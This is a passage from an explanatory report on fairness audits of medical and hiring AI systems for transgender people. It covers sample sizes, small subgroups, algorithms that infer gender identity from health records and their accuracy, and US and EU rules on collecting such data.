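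n = [(1.96 × √(e₀(1 − e₀)) + 0.84 × √(e₁(1 − e₁))) / (e₁ − e₀)]²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, in which an auditor reports a difference that isn't there 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 86

If transgender patients are 1% of the population, finding 86 of them takes about 8,600 records. If only one record in five has the label, it takes about 43,000.

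These numbers apply when every label is correct, one patient's result does not affect another's, and the auditor can check the system's answer for everyone. If the error is a missed disease, only patients who have the disease count toward the total. For a disease that affects 10% of patients, the auditor therefore needs about 86,000 records instead of 8,600.

Wrong labels also increase the number of people an audit needs. If the label is right 48% of the time, the people marked as transgender would have an error rate of 14.8%, and detecting the difference from 10% would take about 340 people instead of 86.

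The calculation also assumes that patients with a label resemble those without one. Suppose 20 of 100 transgender patients have disclosed their identity, mostly at clinics that know them well, and the system is wrong about 10% of them. If it is wrong about 22.5% of the other 80, the true error rate for the whole group is 20%, but the audit finds a rate of 10% and no gap with other patients. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reduce this error.

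*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested how missing labels affect audits that recommend a way to make a model fairer. Hiding race and sex labels from the candidate methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed, which also meant different sampled records, changed it in 53.8%. This is some reassurance for auditors choosing a remedy. But Tomar used the true labels to measure gaps between groups, so the experiment does not show that an auditor can measure those gaps without them.

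### Smaller groups and more tests

Every division of a group increases the number of records needed. If trans women, trans men and non-binary people each make up a third of transgender patients, the auditor needs 86 of each. Adding race makes the groups smaller again. The third row of this table assumes that one trans woman in eight is Black:

| Group tested | People needed | Records, all labelled | Records, one in five labelled |
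| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All transgender patients | 86 | 8,600 | 43,000 |
| Trans women only | 86 | 25,800 | 129,000 |
| Black trans women only | 86 | 206,400 | 1,032,000 |
| All transgender patients, as one of 20 groups tested | 155 | 15,500 | 77,500 |

The last row adjusts for the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no real differences exist. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes each test much stricter and raises n from 86 to 155. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers methods for checking many groups at once.

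Reporting only the worst-off group is also misleading. If a system has a true error rate of 10% for each of 12 groups, and the auditor samples 161 people from each, the highest measured error rate will typically be about 14% by chance. In Tomar's audits, the worst-off combination of race and sex differed in 58% of comparisons between reruns.

Medical datasets are often far too small to detect gaps between groups. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap with its error-based measure takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 groups was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. The 8,000 figure is rough, because the paper's simulations give only 73% power at that size. The table with this figure also lists 1.6 points as the smallest detectable gap for 8,000 patients,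 which is inconsistent with needing 8,000 to detect a 5-point gap unless the two columns count different patients.

Some auditing rules set a minimum share. New York, for example, lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a group's share is a poor guide to how reliable its ratio is. In a pool of a million applicants, a group with a 1% share has 10,000 people, which is plenty for a reliable ratio.

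### Making the most of a small group

Pooling data from several sites is the most direct way to enlarge a group. The 300 transgender patients in *Validation of a Methodology to Investigate Care Inequities for Transgender Patients* came from four parts of the Mayo Clinic, which contributed between 18 and 173 each. The 18 patients at the smallest site would have been too few to support much of a conclusion about that site alone. But a pooled result mostly describes the largest site, and it is only meaningful if all the sites recorded the label the same way.

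Pooling can also create a gap, as it did in the Berkeley admissions figures. Suppose a system errs on 20% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another, whether or not they are transgender. If the first hospital supplies 80% of the transgender patients and half of the others, the pooled error rates are 18% for transgender patients and 15% for the others, although neither hospital has a gap. The auditor should compare patients within each hospital first and then combine the differences.

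Oversampling means deliberately including more members of a small group than a random sample would. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total sample when the auditor has to estimate both groups' rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ_A² / s + σ_B² / (1 − s)] / d²

Here s is the share of the sample that comes from group A, d is the gap to detect, and σ² for each group is its error rate times one minus that rate. With error rates of 20% and 10%, a random sample in which 1% are transgender needs about 12,600 people, 126 of them transgender. The 126 is higher than 86 because the formula handles chance variation differently, and Singh and colleagues advise treating all such figures as approximate. If the auditor can choose the mix, the smallest sufficient sample is about 385 people, made up of 220 transgender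 patients and 165 others.

This saves a lot of money if checking each result is expensive, for instance because a doctor must review the patient's notes. It does not make transgender patients easier to find. If they make up 1% of the population, finding 220 of them still requires 22,000 labelled records. If the auditor recruits them through a specialist clinic instead, those patients may differ from transgender patients elsewhere.

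When the group cannot be made larger, the auditor can at least report an interval. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes audits that apply the same fixed threshold to a group of ten people as to a group of 10,000. In one experiment, on predictions of whether US defendants would reoffend, a 10-point threshold flagged a small group in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while the paper's own test gave the same result in all 20.

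A group can be too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for the result to be significant. With 34 members, there is a 2.8% chance that all would be rejected even if the system treated them like everyone else, just above the 2.5% that the test allows in each direction. An average pymetrics position has about 19 transgender applicants, so the result would not be significant even if such a system rejected every one of them.

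For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a starting assumption called a prior. Their default prior has the same effect on a group's selection rate as adding one imaginary selected applicant and one imaginary rejected one. If a system selects three of ten applicants, the estimate is 4/12, or 33%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 61%. With a prior equivalent to 20 imaginary applicants, half of them selected, the same data would give an estimate of 43%. The smaller the group, the more the estimate depends on the prior, so the auditor should publish the prior with the result.

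The last option is to merge small groups, which can hide the difference the auditor is looking for. Suppose a system is wrong about 10% of most people, but about 20% of trans women, 5% of trans men and 5% of non-binary people. If those three groups are the same size, merging them gives an error rate of 10%, the same as for everyone else. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) warns that a category such as "Other" may combine non-binary people, intersex people and others who have little in common. It recommends evaluating a system on as many groups as the data identifies, even if its developers trained it on fewer.

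Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes learn about a small group from a related one, for example about Black women from Black men. This is riskier in an audit, because estimating the error rate for trans women partly from that of cisgender women assumes the two rates are similar, which is what the auditor set out to test. An auditor who must merge groups can still publish the number of people and the interval for each group, so that readers can see whether the merged figure might hide a difference and a later audit can add to the counts.

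## Whether the labels can be obtained

Even the most efficient of these methods needs some people whose labels the auditor knows, and hospital records often contain few of them. A study of 1.5 million adult patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, found a legal sex for every patient but information on gender identity or sex assigned at birth for only 20%. Gronsbell and colleagues cite that study alongside figures from primary care in Ontario and from unplanned admissions at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. The last column below estimates how many transgender people an auditor would find if they made up 0.8% of those with an answer, which is their share of US adults:

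| Records | Share with an answer | Number with an answer | Transgender, at 0.8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass General Brigham, 1.5 million patients | 20% | 300,000 | 2,400 |
| Ontario, nearly 400,000 patients | 0.8% | 3,200 | 26 |
| Rush, nearly 50,000 admissions | 25% | 12,500 | 100 |

An auditor who needs 86 transgender patients, the number calculated earlier for distinguishing a 20% error rate from a known 10%, would have plenty at Mass General Brigham, barely enough at Rush and too few in Ontario. The real numbers could be quite different. Hospital patients are older than average, which lowers the share who are transgender. But if clinicians mostly fill in the field when a patient raises the subject, transgender patients will be heavily overrepresented among the recorded answers.

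### Why the blanks are unlikely to be random

Many hospitals ask about gender identity only in certain departments, such as psychiatry, endocrinology and gender clinics. A transgender patient who has only come in with a broken wrist may never have been asked. One study that Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed found that most cancer doctors either do not ask or ask in a way that makes patients uncomfortable answering.

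Patients also have reasons not to disclose their gender. In the 2022 US Trans Survey, 24% of respondents said they had avoided care for fear of mistreatment, and 24% had not told their healthcare providers their gender. The first group may have no recent records to audit, and the second will have a blank or misleading gender field. Some people would answer but cannot find a suitable option. At Northwestern Medicine, only about 10% of the patients studied had anything in the fields for sexual orientation or gender identity. The menu had no entry for "nonbinary", so non-binary patients who wanted to give an identity had to choose "other".

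It is hard to say which way this would bias an audit. In the earlier example, the system worked better for patients who had disclosed their identity. It could also work worse for them, because they are more likely to take hormones and their blood test results look less like the data the developers used.

Low completion rates do not mean that people refuse to answer when asked properly. Fenway Health, a Boston provider specializing in LGBTQ care, asks patients the two-step question at registration, and researchers there had answers from 52,746 people. The Veterans Health Administration, which is much less specialized, collected answers from 1.5 million veterans between 2019 and 2022 through online profiles and a health benefits application form.

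### Inferring the label from the rest of the record

When the field is blank, some researchers write an algorithm that guesses who is transgender from other entries. Gronsbell and colleagues found 20 studies that proposed one. All but one used fixed rules, and the exception used a language model trained on biomedical text. A typical algorithm for Kaiser Permanente patients in Georgia and California worked in three steps:

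1. It picked out every patient with at least one relevant diagnosis code or keyword.
2. It looked for further evidence that the patient was transgender.
3. It sorted the remaining patients into transfeminine and transmasculine groups, using hormones, operations and wording in the notes.

*The Burden of Cancer and Precancerous Conditions Among Transgender Individuals* describes the University of Florida's simpler version. It counts a patient as transgender if the identity field lists them as transgender, or if the record contains both a transgender diagnosis code and a keyword such as "MTF" (male to female) in the clinical notes. Requiring both the code and the keyword reduces false positives but misses anyone who has only one of them.

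Each kind of clue can mislead:

| Clue | Example | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis code | Gender dysphoria | Many transgender patients never receive the diagnosis |
| Prescription | Oestrogen for a patient recorded as M | A trans woman recorded as F looks like any other woman on oestrogen |
| Operation | Removal of the testicles | Surgeons also do this to treat cancer |
| Words in the notes | "Transgender", "MTF" | Vocabulary changes, and clinicians confuse the terms |
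| Mismatched fields | Sex male, identity female | Someone may have ticked the wrong box |

Mismatched fields matter most here because the two-step question identifies transgender people by this kind of mismatch. At Partners Healthcare, now Mass General Brigham, reviewers read the charts of patients whom an algorithm had flagged only because their sex and gender fields disagreed, and judged them all to be cisgender. In the veterans' records, an algorithm that relied on such fields alone was 13% accurate. Yet at the Mayo Clinic, where the fields came from surveys and registration, reviewers agreed with the algorithm about every flagged patient they checked. A mismatch is probably good evidence that a patient is transgender when the patient answered both questions, but poor evidence when different people made the entries at different times.

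### What the accuracy figures leave out

The Mayo study, *Validation of a Methodology to Investigate Care Inequities for Transgender Patients*, checked only the people its algorithm had flagged, so it does not establish its conclusion that software can accurately identify transgender patients from health records. Eleven of the 20 studies used the same kind of test. Their scores, which ranged from 34% to 100%, measure the share of flagged people who were transgender, so an algorithm could score 100% while missing most transgender patients.

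Two studies did not test their algorithms. The other seven also looked at patients the algorithm had not flagged, but five of them used chart review, in which a trained reader decides from the record whether the patient is transgender. The reader sees the same notes as the algorithm, so neither can identify a transgender patient who never told a doctor. Two of the five made this worse by reviewing only records that contained a relevant keyword.

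That leaves two studies that compared an algorithm with what patients said about themselves:

| | Streed and colleagues (2023) | DeVone and colleagues (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 52,746 at Fenway Health | 1.5 million veterans |
| Clues used | Diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions | Diagnoses |
| Share of transgender patients found | 87% | 34% |
| Share of flagged patients who were transgender | 89% | 48% |

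If 1,000 veterans had reported being transgender, the second algorithm would have found 340 of them and also flagged about 370 people who had not reported it.

Much of the gap between 89% and 48% comes from how common transgender patients are in each place, rather than from a difference in quality. Streed's algorithm correctly flagged about 87% of transgender patients and wrongly flagged about 1% of other patients. In a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients are transgender, those rates give 870 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 91% of the flags are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 are transgender, there are 87 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so 47% are correct. An auditor who used the algorithm at an ordinary hospital instead of Fenway would therefore get a label about as unreliable as the veterans' one.

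Rarity cannot explain the other gap, between finding 87% of transgender patients and finding 34%. Fenway's patients often go there for gender-related care, which leaves codes and prescriptions in their records, and Streed's algorithm used more of those clues.

Self-reports also have errors. More than half of the veterans with a relevant diagnosis code did not report a transgender identity, and DeVone and colleagues suggest that fear of stigma may be part of the reason. If so, some of the 52% of flags counted as errors were correct, though counting those veterans as transgender would override what they chose to say.

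### Whom the algorithms miss

Most of these algorithms identify transgender people by their gender-related medical treatment, so they miss people who have not had any, whether because they don't want it, cannot afford it or live far from a clinic that offers it. They also miss young people on a parent's insurance who ask the doctor not to use a code that would reveal they are transgender. The Kaiser Permanente researchers concluded that health records alone could not identify non-binary patients. At a group of HIV clinics in the Bronx, the algorithm was significantly less accurate for Hispanic patients.

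The undercount can be large. In CancerLinQ, a database of American cancer patients, an algorithm based on diagnosis codes and sex and gender fields would have classed 0.003% of patients as transgender. Most cancer patients are old, but even among people over 65, the Williams Institute estimates that 0.26% are transgender, a share nearly 90 times higher.

A label built this way can also distort a study's results. Manfredi and colleagues used diagnosis codes in insurance claims to identify transgender women, then studied their rates of prostate cancer. Critics wrote in two letters to the journal that these codes can also capture people being treated for something else, including prostate cancer. Only 31.5% of the people labelled as transgender women had a record of hormone therapy, compared with 71% in similar datasets.

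Gronsbell and colleagues want researchers to stop reconstructing gender from incomplete records and to work on better ways of asking about it. That is sound advice for future data, even apart from the ethical objections to guessing. For an audit of old records, it may be more useful to follow a suggestion they quote from Alpert and colleagues and name the group by the evidence for it, as in "people with cervixes as evidenced by procedure codes". An auditor could likewise report error rates for "patients recorded as M with an oestrogen prescription". That group is not the same as transgender women, but it may be more relevant to a blood-test tool, and the label makes clear that the group is defined by records rather than identity.

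### What American record software must offer

Hospitals can record an answer only if their software has a field for it. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying record software. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023), which includes ONC, said that certified products supported care by 78% of office-based doctors and more than 96% of hospitals.

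ONC published a rule known as HTI-1 in January 2024. ONC's fact sheet on the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023), says the rule replaced the codes for sex and gender identity and added fields for pronouns, the name a patient uses, and HL7's "sex parameter for clinical use". The US Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI) is the minimum set of data that systems should be able to exchange. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the rule also made USCDI version 3, which includes gender identity, the baseline for certified software from January 2026.

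HTI-1 also covered AI, requiring developers of certified software to show clinicians a "model card" for predictive tools, with details such as the training data and how well the tool had performed for different demographic groups. HHS intended this partly to help users judge whether a tool was fair.

President Trump's order on the definition of sex reversed policy in January 2025. Drummond Group's *What ONC’s 2025 Enforcement Discretion Means for Health IT Developers* explains that in March ONC paused enforcement of the requirements on gender identity, sexual orientation and the expanded sex fields for 12 months. AHIMA (2025), the professional association for people who manage health records, reports that a revised data standard, USCDI v3.1, removed or changed those elements to comply with the order.

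In December 2025 the agency proposed a rule, HTI-5, to write these changes into its regulations. The proposal (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025) would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The patient fields it would have dropped included gender identity and all three that HTI-1 had added (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The final rule of October 2026 went much less far. It removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 alone, as Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports. The proposal had a section on patient demographics and another on USCDI v3.1. The table of contents of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists neither, although most of the other headings survive. ONC therefore seems to have adopted the AI part of the proposal and left the patient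 fields as they were:

| | HTI-1 | HTI-5 as proposed | HTI-5 as adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | New codes | Revise | Apparently unchanged |
| Gender identity | New codes | Remove | Apparently unchanged |
| Sex parameter for clinical use | Added | Remove | Apparently unchanged |
| Pronouns, name to use | Added | Remove | Apparently unchanged |
| Model cards for predictive tools | Required | Remove | Removed |

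If that reading is right, certified software must still let a user record every field in the table. The requirement will have little effect if ONC declines to enforce it, as it did in March 2025. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, most of HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the model-card duty lasts until then.

### No longer required, and forbidden

Neither the enforcement pause nor HTI-5 forbids hospitals from asking patients about gender identity. KFF Health News' *Doctors Will No Longer Be Required To Record Patients’ Sexual Orientation* reports, citing Stat, that providers may still collect the information if they want to. Even HTI-1 could only add fields to the software, and hospitals still had to decide whether to ask. ONC stated that adopting the clinical sex parameter, pronouns and name to use did not require providers or patients to record them.

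The federal government's own forms are different, because the order tells agencies not to request gender identity. In February 2025 Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, dropped the question from its enrollment forms, and the US DOGE Service said it had removed gender identity from veterans' personal information pages. DeVone's study took some of its self-reports from veterans' online profiles, so researchers may not be able to repeat that test on newer patients. The Veterans Health Administration is also phasing out medical treatment for gender dysphoria, and Gronsbell and colleagues therefore expect the diagnosis codes to disappear from its records. New codes will presumably become rare, which would also leave the algorithms with less data.

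The end of the model-card duty leaves patients' labels intact, but auditors lose a standard place to find out which groups a developer compared and on what data. The card would also have been a natural place to document the source of the sex variable, as Albert and Delano advise. Developers may still publish one, and a hospital can insist on it when it buys the software, but a small clinic has little bargaining power.

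### What EU law allows

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of several sensitive kinds of data, including data about health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex is not one of these kinds, so auditors can compare women with men relatively easily. Gender identity isn't named either, but a label based on a diagnosis or a hormone prescription clearly involves health data. A cautious company would treat any transgender label as sensitive.

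The EU's AI Act contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. In the text adopted in 2024, it applies to providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes most hiring tools and many medical ones. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary, on conditions that include the following:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse, protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls who has access.
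- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

The EU amended the act in 2026. The European Commission's proposal for that amendment would have extended the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so anyone relying on the exception needs to use the amended text.

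Because of the ban on sharing, a vendor that held applicants' gender identities under the 2024 exception could test its own system but could not pass the labels to an outside auditor. The arrangement described earlier, in which applicants give their labels directly to an independent organisation, could avoid this problem by relying on their explicit consent. But even where EU law permits the use of such data, applicants can leave the question blank, as many American patients do.

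### Employers and online platforms

Employers usually have less demographic data than hospitals. The EEO-1 covers only employees, and about half of the pymetrics applicants have no recorded gender. Only 0.07% of all applicants are recorded as "other". Roughly 0.27% of US adults are transgender and non-binary, so if the applicants resembled US adults and 48% answered, about 0.13% should appear as "other". Job applicants are younger than the average adult, so the shortfall is probably larger than this suggests. Some non-binary applicants may have picked "male" or "female", and some may have had no third option.

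An employer has no clinical notes from which to infer the missing labels, and New York's rule would not let an auditor use inferred labels anyway. The employer would have to ask applicants, who may reasonably fear that the recruiter will see their answers.

Online platforms often ask for gender at sign-up, and some infer it to target advertising, so an account may have both a stated gender and an inferred one. Facebook began offering American users more than 50 gender terms in 2014. A long menu does not by itself identify transgender people, since a trans woman may simply choose "female". Unlike a hospital or an employer, a platform can survey a random sample of a very large number of users. At a prevalence of 0.8%, about 11,000 completed two-step questionnaires would yield the 86 transgender people needed in the earlier example, if transgender users were as willing to answer as everyone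 else.
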